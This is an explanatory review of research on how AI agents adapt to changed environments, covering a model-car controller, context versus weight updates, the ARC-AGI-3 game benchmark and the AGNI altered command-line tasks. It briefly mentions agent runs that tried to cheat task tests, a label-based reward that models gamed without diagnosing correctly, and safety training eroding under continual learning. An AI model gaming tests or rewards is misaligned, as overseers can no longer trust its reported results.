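Domberg and Schildbach first trained the controller of a one-tenth-scale car in simulation for 10 million steps. When they moved it to the real car, the car drove jerkily and crashed. Its driving became stable after about 10,000 steps, or 8 minutes, but it took about 40,000 steps, or just over half an hour, to earn about as much reward as in simulation. They then put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by about 20%, and the car adapted in about 10,000 steps by driving more slowly. The average error in its predicted observations barely changed when the wheels lost grip, even though the car began spinning out of corners, which is one reason to monitor the reward as well.

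Domberg and Schildbach also slowed the motors in one leg of a simulated four-legged robot. It walked steadily again after an average of 5,000 steps, or four minutes, but in one run the measures never settled and the controller stopped adapting. They conclude that the number of steps needed is proportional to the size of the change. The car experiment is consistent with bigger changes taking longer to adapt to, but two changes on one car, with no independent measure of their size, can't establish proportionality.

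This kind of adaptation requires making mistakes, usually more than one. That may be acceptable for a model car in a laboratory, but it rarely is for a full-sized car on a road.

Neural networks also tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Domberg and Schildbach deliberately did nothing to prevent it because they reasoned that old knowledge may now be wrong. But if someone takes the socks off, the car may have to relearn how to drive fast.

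A model that keeps learning can forget its safety training as well as its skills. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from Oxford AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, points out that a model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else. It gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that keeps learning from whether users are satisfied. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant might gradually learn to refuse less, even if no one attacks it. There is no reliable way to remove a bad lesson from the weights, whereas a company can delete a bad document from an agent's files. Oxford AIGI thinks that large-scale learning of this kind is still a long way off for leading models.

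A model that has learned a new fact may still not use it. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes models trained on new facts, some of them absurd, such as that the official language of Japan is Swedish. In some cases, a model gave the new answer when it replied directly, but when it reasoned first, it recalled the new fact, dismissed it as fictional and went back to the old one. Ordinary updates, such as a new 14-day refund period, are far more plausible, so this result probably overstates the problem for them.

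### Retraining by the developer

To release a new version, the developer collects new data and feedback, trains the model further, tests it and replaces the old version. The developer decides when to do this, rarely in response to a single customer's problem. The changes affect everyone who uses the new version, and testers can examine a model that won't change until the next release.

The main weakness of retraining is delay. In Oxford AIGI's example, a coding assistant repeats the same mistake on a team's code however often the team corrects it. Even the next version may not fix this, since retraining on public data won't teach it the team's private conventions. Changing the weights can also make a new version lose some of the old one's skills, so a company that relies on those skills has to test them again.

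### Context, weights or both?

Few studies have compared these routes on the same tasks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* did so with Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open-weight model, on 109 tasks in four environments. The agent fixed bugs in one Python project (22 tasks), handled files and did related jobs in simulated apps (21), measured temperatures and melting points in a simulated laboratory (22), and repaired queries to a financial database (44). It received the tasks in each environment one at a time, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five different task orders.

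For each task, the agent made 16 separate attempts, and its score was the share that succeeded. It could learn from these attempts only after they were scored, so the score reflects what it had learned from earlier tasks. It then made another round of attempts for practice, which did not count toward the score. An automatic grader gave it feedback, such as how many tests had passed, but it never saw a reference answer or got help from a stronger model.

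The harness adapted the model in context by putting transcripts of earlier attempts in the input. To adapt the model through its weights, the researchers mainly used GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task and makes the choices in the above-average ones more likely. This training changed only a small set of added weights. The table shows the success rates for both approaches. The in-context results are for the policy with the best average, which kept only successful attempts and stopped adding them once the space for transcripts was full.

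| Environment | No adaptation | Weights (GRPO) | Context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python project | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Simulated apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Financial database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Adapting through context improved performance much more than updating weights. The researchers chose the context policy for this comparison after seeing the results, but even the worst of the four context policies averaged 43.5%. The database was the only environment where weight updates did about as well as context. It had twice as many tasks as the others, so weight updates may need more tasks to work well, though the database also differed in other ways.

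The case for using both context and GRPO is weaker. Under the best context policy, adding GRPO raised the average by only 2.2 points, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 for the two averages, and it lowered success in the simulated apps. The gain was clearer when the harness also kept failed attempts and stopped adding attempts once the space was full. In that setup, GRPO added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. The training method also matters. A second method, SDPO, trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a successful attempt or feedback. SDPO alone lowered the average to 27.1%, and combining it with context had mixed effects.

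The transcripts help explain these results. Agents with past attempts in their input spent less time looking things up, presumably because the answers were already there, but they also skipped checks that the new task needed. On the last database task in one of the task orders, the agent submitted a query without running it first in all 16 attempts, and all 16 failed. With GRPO added, agents still looked up less but checked more. In a task that required splitting a $119 electricity bill among four people, an agent with context alone asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted without checking. An agent with both context and GRPO asked for the correct $29.75 and read the requests back before submitting. The study doesn't establish that the extra checks caused the higher scores, and on the database task, agents with GRPO ran their queries first and still failed.

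Experience from one environment could help or hurt in another. Transcripts from each of the other three environments improved success on the Python project but reduced it in the simulated apps.

The study reports the number of attempts, tokens and training steps used, but gives no figures for money or time. GRPO used 32 attempts and eight training steps per task. Agents that adapted only in context also made 32 attempts per task, without the training, but had to process up to about 76,000 extra tokens of past work each time. Few businesses could try every job 32 times and have a program grade each attempt, so the gains in ordinary use might be smaller for both methods.

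More importantly, these environments were new, but their rules didn't change. If the rules had changed halfway through, the old transcripts and the trained weights could both have misled the agent.

### Practising on many environments

A developer can also train a system to learn quickly. Suppose a game has two levers, one of which opens a door, and the player gets five tries. If the left lever always works during training, the system learns to pull the left one. But if the correct lever is chosen at random for each new game and stays the same for all five tries, always pulling left succeeds 2.5 times out of 5 on average. Trying one lever and remembering the result succeeds 4.5 times on average, because only the first try is a guess. Training rewards this second strategy, and the system can later use it in a new game without any change to its weights. Researchers call this meta-learning,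 or learning to learn.

DeepMind applied this idea on a large scale with its Adaptive Agent (AdA), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). It trained AdA on an enormous variety of tasks in a simulated 3D world. Objects could turn into other objects when they touched, often by rules that the agent had to discover. AdA got several tries at each task and could remember its earlier tries, and the training favoured tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. With its weights frozen, AdA often improved at new tasks from the same world within a few tries, about as quickly as people did.

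The model car's controller was trained in a single simulation and had to change its weights over thousands of steps to adapt. AdA adapted quickly, but only after billions of training steps, and its new tasks were made of the same kinds of objects and rules as the old ones. The step counts aren't directly comparable because driving a real car and solving a simulated puzzle are very different problems. Domberg and Schildbach suggest exposing their controller to changes during its original training so that it adapts faster later, which would bring it closer to AdA's approach.

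Adding GRPO to context in the 2026 comparison was similar to this idea on a small scale, because the model trained with its past attempts in the input and could learn how to use them. For interruptions, Wu and colleagues similarly propose training models on simulated updates and penalising self-doubt and panic. Researchers have also trained agents on altered versions of terminal tasks, as a later section describes. In each case the developer has to choose which kinds of change to include, and good results on those don't guarantee that the system will cope with a kind nobody anticipated.

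## Can models work out an unfamiliar environment from scratch?

AdA's new tasks resembled the ones it had trained on. ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test because its designers tried to make the games unlike existing video games and unlike each other. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%. By September one model had scored 99.9%, though that figure depends heavily on the software around the model.

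### Games without instructions

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use some combination of five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to recreate a pattern shown in the top left of the screen.

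According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that describes the benchmark, the games rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or pictures of real objects, and no conventions such as green meaning "go". The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. To check that luck wouldn't be enough, the designers had programs press keys at random for up to a million steps, and random play could not solve any level after the first. They also compared the games with each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

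Of the 135 games, ARC Prize published 25 as a demonstration and keeps the rest in two private sets of 55, which are harder and mostly use different mechanics. One private set is for a public competition. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the other, the semi-private set. These models run on their developers' servers, so each test carries a small risk that the games leak. All official scores come from the semi-private set, because anyone can train a model on the public games or write down their solutions.

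### How well people do

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions with no instructions. About ten people tried each game, once each, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. This is what ARC Prize means when it says people can solve 100% of the environments.

People often fail to solve ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each public game. Across these games, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players completed the easiest game, but only two of 12 completed one of the hardest. Some of those who failed may not have tried for long. Across all the testing, half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had at least 20.

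The headline comparison in March, 100% for people against less than 1% for AI, therefore compared two different measures. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people solved, while the AI figure is an efficiency score. In a forum post, *momom2's shortform*, momom2 called the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measures to produce an impressive result, and guessed that an average person would score between 40% and 80% on the AI scale. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) later put the average for human testers at about 48% on the public games. The gap in March was therefore closer to 48 points than 100, which is still very large.

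### How the scoring works

For each level that a model completes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, the ratio is 0.5 and the level score is its square, 25%. If the model needs 100, the formula would give 1%. Squaring heavily penalizes the extra actions used in trial and error. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%.

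Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. Suppose a model completes the first three levels, each with twice the human number of actions, and then gets stuck. It scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% ÷ 15, or 10%. It would have scored 40% if it had used the human number of actions on those three levels. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

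Two caps limit the score. The first limits the ratio for a level to 1.15, so that one shortcut can't dominate the result. (The paper's text gives the highest level score as 115%, but its formula squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132%.) The second limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that finishes four levels out of five gets at most 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, however quickly it played them. A small bonus for speed can therefore make up for a slow level in the same game, but not for an unfinished one.

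The human baseline has changed since the launch. It was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported in March in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize found that a lucky early choice could make this standard unreasonably tight, and in April it switched to the median player on each level. The April edition of the paper calls this the "upper-median" and gives the example of the third-best of four or five players who finished a level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, uses the median. The two can differ only slightly, if at all. More importantly, both exclude everyone who failed to finish the level, so a model that matches the baseline has matched a typical successful player, who on the harder levels is better than a typical person.

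### From below 1% to 30%

These are some of the official scores from 2026, in the order in which ARC Prize reported them:

| Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The differences at the top of the table mean very little. In March, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37% to Claude Opus 4.6's 0.25%, but after the baseline changed, Claude led with 0.50% to Gemini's 0.40%. The early scores are also not strictly comparable with the later ones. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation rewrote its instructions to invite models to carry information from one move to the next. It didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The new wording may account for some of the rise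 to 1.5%, but it could hardly account for a rise to 30%.

The squared formula makes progress look more sudden than a count of completed levels would. A model that finishes every level scores about 6% if it takes four times as many actions as a human, and 25% if it takes twice as many. However, the early models weren't close to finishing. Replays show them stuck on the first or second level.

### Why the early models failed

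For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of the two models playing the public games. It wrote out a correct strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and then checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In the cd82 environment, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth action that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key apply the paint. It never combined the two into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it, and scored 0%.

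The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. In a game about combining keys, one part of the screen resembled Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy bricks. GPT-5.5 treated the whole game as a version of Breakout and spent its actions testing moves that didn't exist.

Finally, models sometimes won a level without understanding why. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake, and winning made the belief look correct. On the second level, which required the player to match shapes and push things, the model kept clicking on targets to fill them.

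The two models tended to go wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and acted on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, including some of the right ones, but kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing.

ARC Prize doesn't say how often each failure occurred. GPT-5.5 didn't provide its reasoning in ordinary tests, so the analysis of that model relies on separate runs that prompted it to describe its thinking. GPT-5.5's indecision may also have been due to what the harness allowed it to remember.

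### What the harness remembers

In July, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and found two problems with the official harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game again every time. And once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages, including observations the model might still need.

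OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, replaces old material with a summary when the conversation gets too long. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. The 38.3% also isn't comparable with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%, because the public games are easier than the semi-private ones.

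ARC Prize had good reasons for using a plain harness. Before the launch, it asked researchers to build specialised harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on another game, bp35. The paper concludes that the performance of such harnesses on games their designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. That seems a little too strong, since the Duke harness helped with tr87, which wasn't one of the three games either. But a harness can contain a lot of its designers' own understanding of the games, and a score obtained that way doesn't measure how well the model adapts.

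General memory settings are different because they contain no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet made the same distinction. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted settings available to all of a company's customers, provided the company reports the settings and their cost. He acknowledged that this would make comparisons between companies less equal.

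ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses, neither of which gives the model hints about the game. Suppose a model playing the game cd82 works out on its sixth move that the angle of the container decides which side gets the paint. With the Standard harness, the model still has that conclusion on its seventh move only if it wrote it in the notes it chose to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also passes the model's private reasoning back to it, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction in long games.

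### What GPT-6 Astra did

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, using the same weights. Astra must have completed nearly every level to score 99.9%, because failing only the last level of one ten-level game would have lowered its score by about 0.3 points.

Both figures describe a model together with some form of memory. The Standard score is fairer for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface. It also reflects how well a model decides what to write down, which matters in any job where the harness keeps only the notes. The Provider Adapter score is better evidence of what a customer could get from Astra with its developer's memory features, and the test conditions are arguably closer to those of the human testers, who could remember their reasoning between moves.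 Astra's 99.9% isn't comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which comes from a test without those features. At the setting both companies call "high", Astra's Standard score was 54.8% and Claude Opus 5's was 30.2%, although the label may not mean the same amount of reasoning for both models.

Astra's results also depended on how much it reasoned before each move, but not in a regular way:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost |
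|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, low reasoning effort scored worse than no reasoning. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off has to think in its visible reply, which the harness can keep, while at low effort some of that thinking goes into private reasoning, which the harness discards. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result. It gives one score per setting with no margin of error, so the small differences in the Provider Adapter column may be chance. Maximum effort cost the least with both harnesses, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves.

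In the run with maximum effort and the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Models now generally play a game about as efficiently as people do if they grasp how it works, and fail if they don't. ARC Prize had expected that even a model able to solve the games would need much more exploration than a person.

Astra is more efficient than people in some ways, but it costs more. Its 99.9% score cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

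The replays suggest that Astra avoided the earlier models' mistakes by keeping notes. It made up a compact shorthand for each game and used it to record where objects were, which controls moved them and what it planned to do next. One note gave the turn number, the player's coordinates, what direction the player was facing and whether it was carrying anything. Opus 4.7 had found similar facts in cd82 but never combined them into a description it could plan from.

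In another test, ARC Prize used a harness called PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It then checked its predictions against what happened on screen. The human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize says these results reflect both the model and its tools.

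### Does this show a general ability to adapt?

There is a good case that the progress is real. Astra played games that OpenAI hadn't published or designed, and that ARC Prize had deliberately made different from the public ones. Better memory can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's score with the Standard harness rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With the memory settings switched on, Sol scored only 38.3%, even though the public games it played were easier. In May, models were failing to combine two observations into a plan, but four months later one was doing so in dozens of new games, usually with fewer actions than a successful human player.

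But the games may have been less new to Astra than they were to the human testers. The format has been public since ARC Prize released three preview games in July 2025. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model to explore them, without seeing the private ones. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles about coloured grids. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on such puzzles, the prompt represented the colours as numbers without explaining which number stood for which colour. The model still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning.

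The evidence for ARC-AGI-3 itself is indirect and concerns Claude Opus 5, not Astra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits a model that has trained on games of this type, although the results can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize instead attributes Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning, which allowed it to explore and plan with less help.

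These explanations are compatible. Training on thousands of puzzle games can teach a model to test one key at a time, write down what happens and drop a theory that fails, and these habits are useful in many places. The same approach produced AdA. It is still uncertain how far the habits extend beyond puzzle games. In an encouraging example from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But that is a single success, and the game is a sequel to one with extensive written coverage.

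ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. It points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic rules. Under deterministic rules, the same action in the same state always has the same result. If a key rotates the container once, it will do so again, so one careful experiment can settle a question that would take dozens of trials in a noisy environment. Players can also restart a level after making mistakes.

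Later levels add new mechanics, so a player has to keep learning. In the game ar25, for instance, the first level is about mirrored movement, and the second lets the player move the mirror line as well. But what the player already knows about mirrors remains true.

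## What happens when a familiar task environment changes?

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, an agent starts without a method and has to find one. At the command line, by contrast, a strong model already has methods for most jobs, but they depend on assumptions the instructions don't mention, such as that a directory will accept new files. Singh and colleagues built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), which finds such an assumption in a successful run and breaks it. They then measured how often models could still do the job.

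### Breaking one assumption

In one task, the agent must start a server called MLflow in the background, train a small statistical model and register it there. Agents usually start the server with `nohup`, a standard command that keeps a program running after the user logs out. In AGNI's altered version, a script with the same name intercepts the command and blocks it from starting servers. The instructions and tests stay the same, and the agent can still complete the task by starting the server without `nohup`. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, identified `nohup` as the obstacle and started the server directly. In another, it kept trying commands with `nohup` and failed all three tests.

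AGNI produces these pairs of tasks automatically, with GPT-5.5 in every role:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. If every attempt fails, AGNI drops the task.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and a reference solution, and lists assumptions they relied on that the instructions don't guarantee. These concern what the agent will find, what tools it has, what it may do, and how the system will respond.
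3. It proposes changes that would each break one assumption, edits the environment accordingly, and writes a new reference solution.
4. AGNI runs both solutions in the altered environment. The old one must fail and the new one must pass.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times and must succeed at least once. It then reads the transcripts. AGNI rejects the change if any successful run shows no sign of adapting, or if any run tried to cheat the tests.

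The fourth step matters because most changes to a computer don't affect a given job. For example, deleting a program that the agent never uses would not test its ability to adapt.

The final test has 345 pairs. Of these, 140 use tasks from *Endless Terminals* (2026), a system that generates command-line tasks without human annotation. Another 118 come from TB-Lite, a benchmark for use while developing agents that do command-line tasks. The other 87 come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes as 89 hand-crafted tasks in areas such as security and scientific computing.

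This selection makes the test easier by excluding changes that defeat GPT-5.5 every time. But AGNI also makes the test harder by discarding changes that leave the old solution working and by prompting GPT-5.5 for changes that would lower a weaker agent's score. A drop of 30 points on this test therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary software update would lower an agent's score by 30 points. GPT-5.5 gave 72% of the changes at least 4 out of 5 for plausibility in real use, but it was rating changes it had generated itself.

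### Success before and after the change

Besides the adaptation gap between the original and altered tasks, Singh and colleagues measure how well agents do when told of the change. The agent works in the altered environment but gets a short note that describes the change without suggesting what to do about it. This gives two more measures:

disclosure gain = success when told − success when not told

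recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

Suppose an agent solves 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the altered ones, and 80% of the altered ones when told of the change. Altering the tasks lowers its success rate by 30 percentage points (the adaptation gap), and telling it about the change raises the rate by 20 (the disclosure gain), which recovers two thirds of the loss.

Seven models attempted each task five times, with at most 32 turns per attempt. The table shows their success rates before and after the change.

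| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
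| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1% → 53.4% | 63.6% → 37.6% | 56.2% → 39.8% |

Every model did worse on all three sets after the change. The average drop was smallest on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 16.5 points, partly because the weaker models had low scores there even before the change. Mistral-Large-3 dropped only 14.3 points on that set, but this was about two thirds of its original score, while GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth of its own.

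The ranking of the models also changed. On the original Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.4-mini was slightly ahead of Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but after the change it was more than 12 points behind both. GPT-OSS-120B went from nearly 7 points ahead of Grok-4.20 to 6 points behind. The models that fell behind also lost a larger share of their original scores. For example, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a third of its successes, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost about a sixth.

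The models ran at different settings, and both DeepSeek and Grok had reasoning switched off. The ranking might be different if each model ran at its best settings. Still, DeepSeek adapted well even without reasoning.

Because AGNI takes its assumptions from GPT-5.5's runs, a model that works differently might never encounter the change. But between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs in the altered environments used the changed component, depending on the model and task set, and at most 2.7% of the successful runs did not use it.

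The study has no human baseline. In one altered task, a hidden setting makes the archiving program `tar` add a folder name to every file it stores, so a later command can't find the file it needs. An experienced administrator might also take a while to work out why. Without human results, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from a weakness of AI agents and how much from tasks that are hard for anyone.

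### Noticing a problem and finding its cause

On the altered Endless Terminals tasks, adding a note about the change recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the loss was therefore due to agents not knowing what had changed, and the rest was due to the altered tasks being harder even for agents that knew. An agent may lack this knowledge because it never notices a problem, or because it notices one and can't find the cause. Because the note revealed both the problem and its cause, this result can't distinguish between the two cases.

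Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label at each turn whether the agent had recognised the change, diagnosed it and revised its strategy. Trying a new method that fails doesn't count as revision. The last row below gives the share of runs that passed the task's tests.

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |
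| Solved the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models noticed about equally often that something was wrong, but Grok was much worse at finding the cause. Grok also retried a failed approach, or a superficial variation of it, at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such retry, Grok's next step was another retry 45% of the time, versus 9% for GPT-5.5.

Every model was more likely to succeed if it diagnosed the obstacle before getting past it. GPT-OSS-120B passed 64% of the runs in which it did both, but 22% of those in which it got past the obstacle without diagnosing it. This doesn't prove that diagnosis caused the difference, because changes that are easy to diagnose may also occur in easier tasks.

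The labels are weaker evidence than the success rates, which come from ordinary test programs. The study reports no human check of the labels, and GPT-5.5 labeled its own runs as well as its competitors'. Grok ran without reasoning while GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort, which may explain some of the difference in diagnosis.

More reasoning helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's effort from low to high increased its success after the change from 41.5% to 61.9%, and reduced the gap between its success before and after the change from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B also improved, from 22.2% to 35.3%, but its gap only shrank from 52.8 to 48.9 points because it got better at the original tasks too. Kimi-2.6 solved 65.5% of the altered tasks with no reasoning, more than GPT-5.4-mini did at high effort. It solved 74.7% at medium effort and 70.8% at high effort. Singh and colleagues mention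 overthinking as a possible reason for the decline, but with only 140 pairs, the four-point difference could be chance.

### Changes that cause no error message

Unlike a refused command, some of AGNI's changes produce no error, and these misled even the strongest model in the study. One task asks the agent to count how many lines in some log files contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The altered version stores the files in a different text encoding, which puts an extra zero byte between the letters, so a normal search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that the zero counts were suspicious and repeated the search, but still reported zeros. GPT-5.4-mini, the weaker model overall, inspected the bytes in one of its runs, decoded the files and got the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8.

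In another task, GPT-5.5 had to build a login service. A setting in the altered environment made the finished program crash on startup, although it still built without errors. In one run, the model launched the program, found the crash and fixed it. In another, it checked only that the program file existed, and all ten tests failed. Singh and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how common such mistakes are.

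*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) tested ten models on altered tasks that often contained little evidence of the change. The researchers removed, added or falsified information in the user's request, the written procedures, the background material or the tool descriptions. On two benchmarks, the models lost an average of 21.8% and 26.4% of their original scores. In 27 of the 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original, it never remarked that a value or answer might be wrong.

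That seems to contradict the 80% recognition rates in AGNI, but the 30 runs are all failures, and a false statement in a document doesn't stop a command from working. A smaller analysis of the model Hunyuan-3-High supports this explanation. The model had a net four fewer successes in 19 comparisons when a tool was given a false description, and one fewer in 19 when a tool was removed. A missing tool is obvious as soon as the agent looks for it, but a tool with a false description still runs. The numbers are very small, though, and the two groups contained different tasks.

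### Training on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training could improve adaptation, mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They compared three training sets of 8,000 tasks each, all from Endless Terminals and separate from the test tasks. The first contained only ordinary tasks. The second replaced half of these with altered versions, so no task appeared in both forms. The third paired 4,000 ordinary tasks with altered versions of the same tasks.

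The main training method was again GRPO. The experiments also included ECHO, which additionally trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. The table gives results on Endless Terminals tasks that the model had not trained on.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Before the change | After the change | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
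| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 |
| GRPO, unrelated altered tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| GRPO, paired altered tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| GRPO, paired tasks and labelled actions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

Training on ordinary tasks improved scores on both the original and altered tasks, but the gap widened because the original tasks improved more. Replacing half the ordinary tasks with altered ones more than doubled GRPO's success after the change and reduced its success before the change by almost nothing. The paired set led to slightly higher scores than the unrelated one both before and after the change, but also to a larger gap, so judging by the gap alone would favor the worse agent.

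After the change, ECHO reached 26.3% without training on any altered tasks, almost as high as GRPO when it was trained on them. A better general training method can therefore also improve performance in changed environments, even if a large gap remains.

For the last row of the table, the model had to label the purpose of each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this requirement to the already trained model's instructions raised its success rate in the changed environment from 29.5% to 32.6%. Training with the labels from the start raised it to 37.9%.

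Rewarding particular labelled actions was less successful. Singh and colleagues tried three such rewards, and two had almost no effect on success after the change (38.0% and 38.8%). The third gave credit for trying new fixes after a failure, but only if the model had followed that failure with a diagnosing or revising action. It lowered success to 25.1%. With this reward, the model followed 88.2% of its failures with one of these actions, up from 31.5%, but the share of its commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%. The reward depended on labels and patterns of commands, without any check that a diagnosis was correct.

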